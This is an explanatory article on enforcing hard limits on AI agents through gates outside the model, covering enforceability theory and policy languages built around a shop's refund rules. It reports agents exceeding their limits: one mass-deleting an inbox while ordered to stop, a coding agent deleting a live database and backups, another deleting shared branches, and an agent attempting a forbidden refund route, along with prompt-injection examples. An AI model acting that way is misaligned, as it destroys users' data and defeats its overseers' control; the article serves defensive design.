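# Hard limits on AI agents: execution constraints, invariants, budgets and emergency overrides

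## How AI agents act, and what makes a limit hard

An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as looking up an order or sending an email. The software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next action. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, operate cloud servers and make payments, and a wrong action in any of these jobs can lose money or destroy data.

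Developers restrict agents by writing instructions for the model and by writing code that checks each action before it takes effect. This code can impose a hard limit, which is a limit on an agent's actions that holds whatever the model decides, because software outside the model enforces it. Caps on single payments, daily budgets and lists of permitted recipients can all be hard limits.

### The agent loop and the tool call

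The software developer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter before settling on one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is an operation that a developer makes available to the model, with a name and a list of the inputs it takes.

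The model requests operations, and other software runs them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer's application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. If the model's reply contains a tool request, the application runs the operation, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until a reply contains no tool request. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the developer's application usually sees the request only after the operation is complete.

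A request to use a tool is a tool call. Suppose a customer of an online shop paid $80 for an order that arrived damaged. In the format of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, the shop's agent would ask for the refund roughly like this (some routine header fields are left out):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
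  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "process_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "A-1042",
      "amount": 80.00,
      "reason": "arrived damaged"
    }
  }
}
```

The name selects the tool, and the arguments supply its inputs. No money has moved yet. The application has an exact description of the agent's next action, in fields that ordinary code can read, and can still block that action.

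### Instructions in the prompt and limits in code

The easiest way to restrict the shop's agent is to write "never refund more than the customer paid" in its prompt, the text the model receives before it starts work. Such instructions usually change what models do. But the model receives the instruction as text among other text, and nothing in the loop forces the next tool call to comply with it.

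Sometimes an agent loses an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw, an AI assistant with access to her email, to confirm before acting. It began mass-deleting her inbox while she sent it messages ordering it to stop, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to make room, and that her instruction got lost in the process. She was not certain of the whole story, but the instruction did not prevent the deletions.

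A case from April 2026 is harder to attribute to lost text. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that a coding agent at the software company PocketOS was instructed not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless explicitly asked. During a routine task in the company's test environment, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and set out to fix it on its own. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent then deleted the live database and the backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider.

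People can also persuade a model to ignore its instructions. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, on agents instructed to show each user only the records that user may see. Someone can persuade such an agent to reveal more. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend filtering the records by the user's permissions before they reach the model, so that it has no restricted records to disclose.

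For the refund, the corresponding check in code takes two lines:

```
paid = order_records.price_paid(call.order_id)
if call.amount > paid: block
```

This check uses only the order number and the amount from the model's output, so a persuasive paragraph in the "reason" field has no effect. The price comes from the shop's own records. If the agent supplied the price as well as the amount, a false price would satisfy the check.

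Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation of Claude Code, its coding agent. The program enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt affect what the model attempts but not what the program allows. The documentation also shows that a rule enforced in code can still miss cases. A rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push`, which uploads code to a shared server, does not match the equivalent `git -C . push`. Anthropic warns that this type of rule covers the usual form of a command and is not a security boundary around the program. The refund check is easier to get right because the amount sits in one field and has one meaning.

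### Brooker's box

Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, generalizes this contrast in *Agent Safety is a Box*. He observes that an agent affects the world only through its tools. People choose agents over scripted workflows because agents can handle cases that nobody planned for. A safety method inside the agent has to restrain that flexibility, and strong guarantees about what a model can think are hard to get. Brooker therefore proposes limiting the agent's actions rather than its thinking, with a box that he describes as a "strong, deterministic, exact, layer of control outside the agent". Deterministic means that the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same answer.

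Brooker credits steering and careful prompts with raising the success rate and lowering the cost, but he argues that prompting and alignment work are not enough for safety.

His example is a refund policy under which no refund exceeds the purchase price and each order gets at most one refund. If order *i* cost *pᵢ* and its single refund is *rᵢ* ≤ *pᵢ*, then total refunds cannot exceed the sum of the prices, ∑*pᵢ*, however cleverly someone manipulates the agent. This guarantee is loose, since it still allows every order to be refunded in full.

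Brooker's sample policy is looser still in one respect, because it lets the refund agent call the refund tool whenever the amount is below $500. On its own, that condition would allow a $499 refund on a $20 order, and a hundred such refunds in an afternoon would total $49,900. A box enforces only the conditions someone wrote into it. Brooker adds in a footnote that the tools themselves must not have unexpected side effects that an agent could exploit.

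His employer sells a product built on this design, so the argument should be read with some care, but its logic does not depend on the product. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* takes the same position and calls deterministic external controls the starting point for securing agents, though it also expects that specialised agents might one day replace some of those controls.

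### Four causes, one defence

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might propose a harmful action. In auto mode, a classifier, a second model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, approves the coding agent's actions in place of the user.

An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase), and it issued a delete command against the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. An agent can also make an honest mistake by misjudging an action's blast radius (the most damage it could do), as when it mistakes a shared resource for a test one. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output that redirect the agent from the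 user's task to the attacker's. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote, in a post that cites its Claude Opus 4.6 model, that it did not see this in practice, but later models may differ, and the defence does not depend on this observation.

In the shop, any of the four could produce a $120 refund on the $80 order. An overeager agent might add $40 for the customer's trouble, and a mistaken one might read the price off the wrong order. A customer's email might contain a forged notice from head office authorising $120, or a misaligned model might be diverting money for its own purposes. In each case, the check compares $120 with $80 and blocks the call.

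This matters because the causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. Anthropic points out that overeager behaviour involves no hostile reasoning and looks like sensible problem-solving taken too far. A check that tried to diagnose the cause would have to weigh the agent's own account, and Anthropic removes the agent's messages from its classifier's input so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision. A hard limit on the refund amount does not depend on that account.

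The cause still affects what the agent does after a block. A mistaken agent may correct the figure, while a hijacked one may look for another way to get the money.

### The refund agent and its six rules

Take a shop whose agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send email. The shop sets six rules:

1. No refund exceeds the price paid.
2. Each order is refunded once.
3. Refunds total at most $2,000 a day.
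4. A refund above $500 waits for a person.
5. Nothing is sent after the customer withdraws access.
6. No personal data goes to outsiders, meaning anyone except the customer and the shop's staff.

Rules 1 and 2 are Brooker's. Rules 3, 5 and 6 are adapted from an email and payments assistant, the running example in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical study of such checks. Rule 4 uses Brooker's $500 figure but sends larger refunds to a person, in line with the AWS principle that a human makes the final decision on high-consequence operations.

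The gate is the component that applies the rules. It receives each tool call before the call runs and allows it, blocks it, changes it or escalates it to a person. Ray defines a gate as a function that takes the actions already carried out, the proposed action and any scores from a judge, and returns a decision to allow the action, block it or substitute another. Earlier actions can change the decision. If the shop has refunded $1,950 since midnight, the $80 refund satisfies rules 1 and 2 but fails rule 3, because it would bring the day's total to $2,030.

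An invariant is a condition that must hold after every action. Rule 1 is an invariant because it requires that the amount refunded on any order never exceed the amount paid. Rule 4 becomes an invariant if it is reworded slightly to say that no refund above $500 can exist without a recorded approval.

The gate also needs a rule for cases it cannot decide. If the order records are offline, for example, it has no price to compare with $80. A gate fails closed if it refuses the action whenever the check is missing, broken or undecided, and fails open if it lets the refund through. Claude Code is similarly cautious when it cannot fully parse a command. According to its documentation, it prompts the user for approval instead of treating the command as harmless.

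Gates can err in both directions. A false block refuses a permitted action, and a miss lets a forbidden one through. The two rates have different denominators:

false-block rate = P(blocked | permitted)

miss rate = P(let through | forbidden)

Given correct records, both rates are zero for rule 1, because the check only compares two numbers. Rule 6 depends on whether an email contains personal data, which is a question about meaning, and Ray assigns it to a fallible judge. Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 emails to outsiders, of which 20 contain personal data, and the judge blocks 15 of those along with 49 harmless ones. The miss rate is 5 in 20, or 25%. The false-block rate is 49 in 980, or 5%, but about three quarters of the 64 blocked emails were harmless. The check for rule 6 can still run outside the agent on every email, but it is less certain than the check for rule 1. Whether a rule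 can be checked with certainty depends on its form.

### What hard limits leave open

A permitted action can still be the wrong one. The agent might refund $80 to a customer who kept the goods and lied about the damage, or refund the right customer for the wrong order. A refund of exactly $80 on an $80 order breaks none of the six rules, even if an injected instruction prompted it. The rules also don't require the agent to act, so an agent that never issues a refund obeys all of them but is useless to the shop.

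For this reason researchers count finished work as well as blocked actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, uses the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. It cites one study of agents handling transactions in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked. The agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from a single study and needs independent replication.

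## Which rules a check before execution can enforce

A gate decides whether to allow a tool call based only on the actions already taken and the one proposed. That is not enough information to enforce some rules. Around 2000, computer scientists worked out which rules such a check can enforce for ordinary programs, and Ray extends the analysis to agents whose actions are irreversible.

### Traces and bad prefixes

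A trace is the sequence of actions that have taken effect, and a prefix is the beginning of a trace up to some step. In the theory, a trace can be infinite, since a shop may leave its agent running indefinitely. A rule divides all traces into those that comply and those that do not.

Suppose the agent looks up order A-1042, refunds it, emails the customer and then refunds it again. The fourth action breaks rule 2, which allows one refund per order, and nothing the agent does afterwards can repair the breach. Those four actions form a bad prefix, a finite run of actions that no continuation can make compliant. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix. If *P* is the set of compliant traces, this means:

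*x* ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *n* such that every trace that begins with the first *n* actions of *x* is outside *P*

Rules 1, 3 and 5 are also safety properties because each violation happens at one identifiable action, such as the refund that takes the day's total past $2,000 or the email that goes out after the customer has withdrawn access. The term is technical, so even a rule that isn't sensible, such as "no refunds on Tuesdays", can be a safety property.

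A check before execution cannot enforce the rule "every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one." Even after a thousand actions without a refund, the agent could still pay on the next, so no finite trace can show that the agent has broken the rule. Such a rule is called a liveness property, which means that any finite trace can be continued in a way that complies.

### Schneider's result

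In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The monitor has the steps so far, but not the program's future steps or the runs that the program might have produced in other circumstances. The policy must therefore be one that a single run can satisfy or violate by itself. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor cannot wait for a later step to make it acceptable, because the program might stop before that step. The monitor must also reject a violating run after finitely many steps, because otherwise it would never reject it. A policy that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

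Some safety properties cannot be enforced this way. Schneider's example is a policy that nobody may be denied a resource for longer than a fixed number of seconds. A violation happens at a definite moment, so the policy is a safety property, but a monitor cannot prevent the violation because it cannot stop time. The shop's gate could not enforce "every refund request gets an answer within 24 hours" for the same reason, since the deadline would pass even if the gate refused every action the agent proposed. The gate could enforce a limit of 20 further actions before the answer by refusing the twenty-first, but the customer might then wait forever.

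Basin and his co-authors (2012) added this difference to the theory by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The refund agent's monitor can only observe the arrival of midnight or a customer's decision to withdraw access.

Schneider also described a security automaton, which enforces such rules. It has a current state and a list of permitted transitions, and if no transition exists for the next action, the monitor stops the program. His simplest example forbids sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and has no transition for sending from that state. Rule 5 has the same structure, with the withdrawal of access in place of the file read.

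A system can enforce several rules at once by running one automaton for each rule and allowing an action only if all of them accept it. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) uses this construction inside the core of an operating system. Every automaton reads the same updated memory, and the combined state is bad as soon as one automaton reaches its violated state. Combining automata this way works only for some types of rule. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), which studies the computers that run industrial machinery, lists safety properties among them.

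### Four refund rules as one automaton

To enforce rules 2, 3 and 5, the refund gate has to store which orders the shop has refunded, how much the shop has refunded each day and which customers have withdrawn access. For rule 1, the gate needs only the price from the shop's records.

```
refund(order, amount):
    block if amount > price_paid(order)       # rule 1
    block if order in refunded                # rule 2
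    block if total[today] + amount > 2000     # rule 3
    otherwise allow, add order to refunded,
        and add amount to total[today]

email(customer, text):
    block if customer in withdrawn            # rule 5
    otherwise allow

withdrawal(customer):                         # observed, cannot be blocked
    add customer to withdrawn
```

Suppose the shop has already refunded $1,700 today on other orders. Ana paid $80 for order A-1042, Ben paid $250 for A-1050 and Carla paid $300 for A-1061.

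| Step | Action or event | Decision | Refunded, of these orders | Day's total | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | – | none | $1,700 | none |
| 1 | Refund $120 on A-1042 | Block, rule 1 | none | $1,700 | none |
| 2 | Refund $80 on A-1042 | Allow | A-1042 | $1,780 | none |
| 3 | Refund $80 on A-1042 | Block, rule 2 | A-1042 | $1,780 | none |
| 4 | Refund $250 on A-1050 | Block, rule 3 | A-1042 | $1,780 | none |
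| 5 | Refund $220 on A-1061 | Allow | A-1042, A-1061 | $2,000 | none |
| 6 | Ana withdraws access | Observed | A-1042, A-1061 | $2,000 | Ana |
| 7 | Email Ana about her refund | Block, rule 5 | A-1042, A-1061 | $2,000 | Ana |
| 8 | After midnight, refund $250 on A-1050 | Allow | A-1042, A-1061, A-1050 | $250 | Ana |

A blocked call moves no money, so it leaves the state unchanged. That is why Ben's refund fails at step 4 and goes through at step 8. The gate keeps a separate counter for each day, starting at zero, so it needs a clock that the agent cannot change.

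The automaton also requires that amounts are never negative. If the refund tool accepted −$300, the call would pass rule 1 and lower the day's total, making room for another $300 of refunds.

### Edit automata and actions held back

Many real monitors do more than stop the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions of their own. An edit automaton can appear to accept a series of actions while holding them in a buffer, then release them once the whole series has become legal. Databases treat transactions in much the same way.

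This extra power lets edit automata enforce some rules that are not safety properties. One example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. No finite trace violates this rule permanently, because a confirmation could still follow. An edit automaton enforces it by holding each payment until a confirmation arrives and then releasing both, so a payment that is never confirmed is never sent.

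Ligatti and his co-authors proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable renewal property. A property is a renewal property if an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes comply. It is reasonable if a program can decide whether a finite trace complies, and if doing nothing complies. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is the payment rule if one confirmation can cover all the payments before it.

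A rule that each payment needs its own confirmation falls outside the class. In the sequence payment 1, payment 2, confirmation 1, payment 3, confirmation 2, payment 4, and so on, every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first payment at least one is always unconfirmed, so the automaton can never release what it holds. Ligatti and colleagues give this example with resources that a program opens and closes, and find that an edit automaton can enforce the rule only when there is a single resource.

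Buffering also requires that the program can carry on as if the action had happened. Ligatti and his co-authors point out that a monitor cannot hold back an email while the program waits for the reply. Much of a refund agent's work likewise depends on real responses to its earlier actions.

Related work in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, uses "shields" that replace unsafe actions. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes an algorithm that builds shields from safety properties written as automata.

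### What a gate can enforce on an agent

Ray's gate has less power than an edit automaton because it decides on each call immediately and cannot undo a call it has allowed. When a call would violate a rule, the gate blocks it and waits for the next one, whereas Schneider's monitor has to shut the agent down.

A gate enforces a rule if it is both sound and transparent, the two properties Ray requires. It is sound if the actions that take effect obey the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it lets every action through unchanged whenever the agent's proposals already obey the rule. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound for rules 1 to 6 and a gate that allows everything is transparent.

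The main theorem is that a deterministic gate can enforce a non-empty rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and an automaton of the gate's type can recognise its good prefixes, the finite traces that have not yet broken the rule. The automaton may have a finite set of control states, a fixed number of stored values and a counter for each key, such as an order or a day. A rule is non-empty if at least one trace complies with it. The theorem excludes empty rules because even an idle agent breaks them, which leaves the gate no legal action.

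One direction of the proof constructs the gate from an automaton that recognises the good prefixes, such as the refund automaton. The gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks exactly those actions that would move it into a bad state. The resulting trace never contains a bad prefix, which for a safety property means that the trace complies, so the gate is sound. If the agent's proposed actions already comply, none of them would move the automaton into a bad state, so the gate blocks nothing and is also transparent.

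The other direction is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some trace *x* breaks the rule without containing a bad prefix, so every finite prefix of *x* is also the start of some compliant trace. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of *x* one by one. At each step, the gate has the same history and proposal as it would on one of those compliant traces. Transparency requires the gate to allow the action on the compliant trace, and because the gate is deterministic, it must also allow the action on *x*. The gate therefore allows all of *x*, which breaks the rule, so the gate is not sound.

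We still have to show that an automaton can recognise the good prefixes. We can build one from the gate by running the gate on a finite trace and rejecting the trace at the first refusal. This works because a sound and transparent gate refuses exactly the action that turns a good prefix bad.

Ray shows that random decisions would not extend the range of enforceable rules. Allowing a gate to substitute one action for another does not extend it either, but can make the gate less disruptive, for example by turning a $120 refund on an $80 order into an $80 refund. A gate written in a general programming language can enforce more rules than these automata can, but only safety properties for which a program can decide whether a finite trace is good.

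All this assumes, as Schneider's result does, that the gate receives every action and that the agent cannot tamper with the gate's memory. It also treats a blocked call as if nothing had happened, although in practice the agent learns of the block and may change its plans. Soundness still holds in that case, because it covers any proposal the agent makes next, but the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will still finish its task.

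### Payments that nobody can recall

Without a buffer, a gate cannot reliably enforce the payment rule, because it must allow or block a payment before the agent has had a chance to send the confirmation. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the money is gone. If the gate blocks the payment, it may be interfering with a compliant trace. Traces with and without a later confirmation are identical up to the moment of decision, so even a more sophisticated gate could not tell them apart.

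The gate allowed Ana's refund at step 2 in the table. She then withdrew access, and rule 5 blocked the email that would have confirmed the refund, so even an agent that intended to confirm it would have failed.

The formal version of this argument needs a small correction. Ray defines a gate as sound if no bad prefix takes effect, which is equivalent to compliance when the rule is a safety property. But the payment rule has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allowed everything would count as sound, and the theorem would fail for this example. The proof works if soundness instead requires the whole trace to comply, which is evidently what Ray intends.

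A shop that wants confirmed payments can change its rule to "no payment without an earlier confirmation", which is a safety property. It could also restore the buffer by replacing the payment tool with one that only queues payments, and let other software release each payment when its confirmation arrives. Schneider's paper includes an automaton for fair trading that suggests a third option. Once a customer has paid, the seller can take no action except to serve that customer. A gate that applied this rule to refunds would block everything after a refund except its confirmation. The agent could still stop without confirming, and a broken email server would freeze it, but it could not do anything else before confirming the refund.

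### Rule 6 and the need for a judge

Rule 6, the ban on sending personal data to outsiders, has the form of a safety property, because emailing a customer's address to an outsider is a single, definite action that can't be undone. But the gate can't determine from the call's fields whether "the lady at number 12 who returned the wheelchair" counts as personal data.

The theorem assumes the answers to such questions. Ray lets the gate consult an oracle, a fixed list of yes-or-no facts from outside, and proves the result relative to those facts. The price lookup in rule 1 can serve as an oracle if the shop's records are correct. For rule 6, the answers come from a judge, either a person or a classifier, that can make mistakes. The gate then exactly enforces the rule "no email that the judge flags goes to an outsider". How close this comes to rule 6 depends on how accurate the judge is, so Ray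 analyses such rules by their false-block and miss rates instead.

The shop could do without the judge by adopting a stricter rule that the gate can check exactly. As Schneider notes, a monitor that enforces a stronger policy also enforces any weaker policy that the stronger one implies, but it stops some runs that the weaker policy would permit. For example, the gate might block all email to outsiders once the agent has opened a customer's record. If records are the agent's only source of personal data, this guarantees compliance with rule 6, but it also blocks a harmless note asking the courier for a new delivery slot.

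Even a perfect judge could not enforce a slightly different rule, that nothing an outsider receives may depend on a customer's personal data. An agent could break this rule by asking the courier to come on Tuesday for customers with a medical condition and on Friday for everyone else. Neither message contains personal data, and the leak becomes visible only when someone compares runs. This is a rule about information flow, which is Schneider's example of a policy that execution monitoring cannot enforce, because a monitor checks one run at a time. A stricter rule, such as no email to outsiders at all, would again prevent the leak.

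### Whether a rule can ever fire

A gate can correctly enforce a useless rule. If rule 3 blocked a refund only when the day's total was both above $2,000 and below $200, no sequence of actions could trigger it. Anyone building a rule language would want a tool that checks before deployment whether the automaton can reach a bad state, and warns them if it can't.

Ray proves that no such tool can exist for any rule language with two counters that a rule can raise, lower and test for zero. The proof uses the Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters and a list of instructions. Each instruction either adds one to a counter, or checks whether a counter is zero and subtracts one if it is not, and then jumps to another instruction. No program can determine, for every such machine, whether it ever halts.

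Any of these machines can be rewritten as a rule. The rule's automaton has one state for each instruction, with "halt" as the bad state, and each action by the agent carries out one instruction. The rule can fire exactly when the machine halts, so a tool that could always determine in advance whether a rule can fire could also determine whether any of these machines halts, which is impossible in general. A gate could still enforce the rule, since each check takes a single simple step.

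Caps, quotas and revocation rules need only a less expressive language, and Ray defines one. Its counters only go up, and each test compares one counter (plus the proposed amount, if needed) with a fixed number. An action that names one customer or order can touch only the counters for that customer or order, and the rules must work independently of each other. Under these restrictions, deciding whether any rule can fire is in PSPACE, which means the memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The running time can still be exponential in the worst case.

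Two simplifications make this possible. First, every total above $2,000 has the same consequences under rule 3, so the tool can treat them all as $2,001. That leaves 2,002 whole-dollar values to check instead of infinitely many. Second, if a shop has a separate cap for each of a million customers, the tool needs to examine only one customer. No customer's counter affects another's, so if any customer can exceed the cap, a single customer acting alone can do it.

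This language can express rules 2, 3 and 5 if a trusted clock labels each refund with its day. It can't express rule 1 as written, because that rule compares the amount with a price that varies from order to order. It can if the lookup makes the comparison first and attaches the result to the call. The overhead is modest. The time to find a counter grows with the logarithm of the number of stored keys, and storage grows in proportion to that number, so under rule 2 the shop must keep a record of every order it has refunded.

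These results are theoretical and come from a single-author preprint. Ray's experiments concern fallible judges, not these theorems. A script tests the simplifications exhaustively on small cases, with caps up to three and traces up to five actions, but Ray describes it as a regression check, not a machine-checked proof.

A language designer could keep caps, quotas and revocation in a restricted core that a tool can analyse, and treat anything beyond it as ordinary code that needs testing. A rule such as "today's refunds never exceed today's sales" would fall outside that core because it compares one counter with another, even though a gate could enforce it in two lines. The difference between two rising counters can rise and fall, so a language that freely permits such comparisons again becomes too expressive for a tool to analyse.

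Even with the restricted language, a tool can find only rules that never fire, not rules that fire in the wrong cases or differ from what their author meant. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. People can make mistakes too. Schneider warned that a rule against sending holds only if its definition of "send" includes every way the system can send, and some of those may be hard to find. If the shop's refund tool automatically emails a receipt, a refund to Ana after step 6 breaks rule 5, but the automaton has no record of the email.

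## Writing invariants and combining them into a bundle

To enforce its six rules, the shop must write them in a form that a gate can execute. It must also decide what happens when no rule covers a call and when two rules conflict. The result is an invariant bundle, the set of invariants that a gate enforces together, with their defaults, precedence and version. Many products call it a policy set.

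### What the rule languages can express

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In their language, rule 4, which sends refunds above $500 to a person, would look roughly like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger process_refund
check amount_above_500
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of its task. The check lists conditions that must all hold. The enforcement can stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action or have the model re-examine its plan. The last option is not a hard limit, because the model still makes the decision.

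Each condition names a Python function that receives the user's request and the steps so far. AgentSpec can therefore express almost anything a programmer can compute, but a manager cannot tell from the rule whether `amount_above_500` is correct. AgentSpec allows any action that triggers no rule.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite default, so the gate blocks any call that matches no rule. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on its arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, search lists and match text patterns, but they cannot refer to earlier calls or to the shop's database. Progent adapts by changing the policy instead. A language model writes the first version from the user's request and proposes updates as tool results arrive. For example, once the agent has looked up Ana's order, a $500 refund limit could be narrowed to $80 on order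 A-1042 only.

Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that handle office work, banking, travel and Slack messages. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test setup automatically approved every request for wider privileges.

Rules about the order of actions need a record of earlier calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C that keeps one. Its rules take these forms:

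- `Before`: a refund requires an earlier call that identified the customer.
- `After`: a refund requires a later confirmation email.
- `Seq`: the run must contain a particular call followed by another.
- `Forall`: every call to a tool must satisfy a condition.
- `Exists`: the run must contain at least one call of a given kind.

`Before` and `Forall` rules are safety properties. The other three are liveness properties, so no gate can guarantee them. If the agent tries to finish without making a required call, Agent-C ends the run with an error, but the refund has already gone out unconfirmed.

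In simulated retail and airline customer service, agents using GPT-5 followed the tool-use policies 83.7% of the time without Agent-C and 100% with it.

Cedar and Open Policy Agent (OPA) are general policy engines built for ordinary access control. An application describes a request to the engine and receives a decision. Cedar, which AWS created, uses policies that permit or forbid a principal (whoever is acting) to take an action on a resource. These policies can also take into account further facts, called the context. Cedar has no loops and cannot fetch data, which limits what it can express but makes its policies easier to analyse automatically. OPA's language, Rego, can search nested records and return any structured answer, such as "escalate", so it can express more but is harder to analyse.

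| Language | Typical rule | Access to earlier calls | When no rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | On this event, under these conditions, intervene | Through Python functions | The action runs |
| Progent | Allow or forbid this tool with these arguments | Only by updating the policy | The gate blocks the call |
| Agent-C | Allow this call only after that one | Full record | The call runs |
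| Cedar | Permit or forbid this action on this resource | The gate must supply the facts | Cedar denies the request |
| OPA | Compute a decision from these facts | The gate must supply the facts | The author chooses |

### The refund rules in Cedar

The bundle below covers all six rules. Amounts are in cents, because Cedar's basic numbers are whole numbers.

```
// The agent may use three tools.
permit (
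    principal == Agent::"refunds",
    action in [Action::"look_up_order",
               Action::"process_refund",
               Action::"send_email"],
    resource
);

// Rule 1: no refund exceeds the price paid.
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
unless {
    context has amount && context has price &&
    context.amount > 0 && context.amount <= context.price
};

// Rule 2: each order is refunded once.
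forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
unless { context has refunded && !context.refunded };

// Rule 3: refunds total at most $2,000 a day.
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
unless {
    context has today && context.today + context.amount <= 200000
};

// Rule 4: a refund above $500 waits for a person.
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
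unless {
    context.amount <= 50000 ||
    (context has approved && context.approved)
};

// Rule 5: nothing is sent after the customer withdraws access.
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
unless { context has withdrawn && !context.withdrawn };

// Rule 6: no personal data goes to outsiders.
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
unless {
    (context has outsider && !context.outsider) ||
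    (context has flagged && !context.flagged)
};
```

A call goes through only if a permit applies and no forbid does. Cedar denies any call that no permit covers (default deny), so a tool the shop installs next month stays unavailable until someone permits it.

Even with default deny, the bundle may not fail closed. If Cedar cannot evaluate a policy, for example because a fact is missing, it ignores that policy and decides using the others. If the shop had written rule 5 as "forbid when `context.withdrawn`" and the list of withdrawals were offline, Cedar would ignore the rule, the permit would still apply, and the email would go out. The version above forbids the email unless the gate has confirmed that the customer has not withdrawn. A fact of the wrong type can also cause an error, so the gate should check each request against a schema (a declaration of the expected fields and their types)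 before the policies are evaluated.

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", but rule 4 requires a pause. Cedar also returns the policies that caused a denial, so if only rule 4 caused it, the gate can hold the refund and ask a person. A $600 refund on a $550 order also breaks rule 1, so the gate can block it without asking anyone.

### Which rule takes precedence

In Cedar, any forbid overrides every permit, whatever order the policies come in. The documentation for Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, describes a similar format based on Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Its gate checks denials first, then policies that redirect the agent with advice, then permissions, and it denies any call that matches no policy. A separate setting controls what happens when the check itself hits an error. One option, "proceed", appears to let the call through.

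Large organisations often have several layers of rules, from a company-wide policy down to one written for a single task. Progent checks forbid rules first within each layer, and consults a lower layer only if no rule in the higher one matches. Lower layers therefore cannot override a company-wide ban or permission. For example, if the company's policy explicitly allows all email, a department's ban on emailing customers who have withdrawn access has no effect in Progent, whereas in Cedar it would override the company's permission.

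Shi and colleagues claim a stronger guarantee than this procedure provides. They state that adding a task policy to a general policy never allows a call that the general policy alone would block. But a general policy with no rule about refunds blocks them by default when used alone. When the two policies are combined, the gate passes the refund call down to the task policy, which may allow it. The procedure guarantees only that the task policy cannot lift an explicit ban, so a company that uses it should write its bans into the general policy and not rely on the default block.

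### Where the facts come from

The bundle is only as reliable as the data in its context, so the price and the order's status come from the shop's records, the date from a trusted clock, the day's total from the gate's own log, and approvals and withdrawals from the systems that record them.

Agent-C obtains such facts by running read-only functions that the tools' developers provide, just before the call. Kamath and colleagues describe a simulated customer who paid by credit card but demanded a refund to PayPal. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt and still attempted the PayPal refund. With Agent-C, a function compared the requested payment method with the recorded one, and the agent refused.

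Trusted records don't help if the agent looks up the wrong order, because rule 1 would then compare the refund with that order's price. Agent-C's sample rule for opening an order partly addresses this by requiring an earlier call that identified the customer and checking that the order belongs to that customer. The shop's six rules include no such condition, and it would be worth adding one. In the example, however, the earlier call only searches for an account by email address, so anyone who knows Ana's address could pass the check.

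### Actions that are safe only separately

An agent that may read customer records and may email outsiders can leak the records without exceeding either permission. A gate that checks each call separately allows both steps.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, addresses this with a list of combinations that must not occur in one session. Each tool belongs to an action type, such as "read" or "send externally". Let *H* be the set of types the session has already used and *X* the set of prohibited pairs. The composition rule blocks an action of type *t* if:

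there is an *h* in *H* such that {*h*, *t*} ∈ *X*

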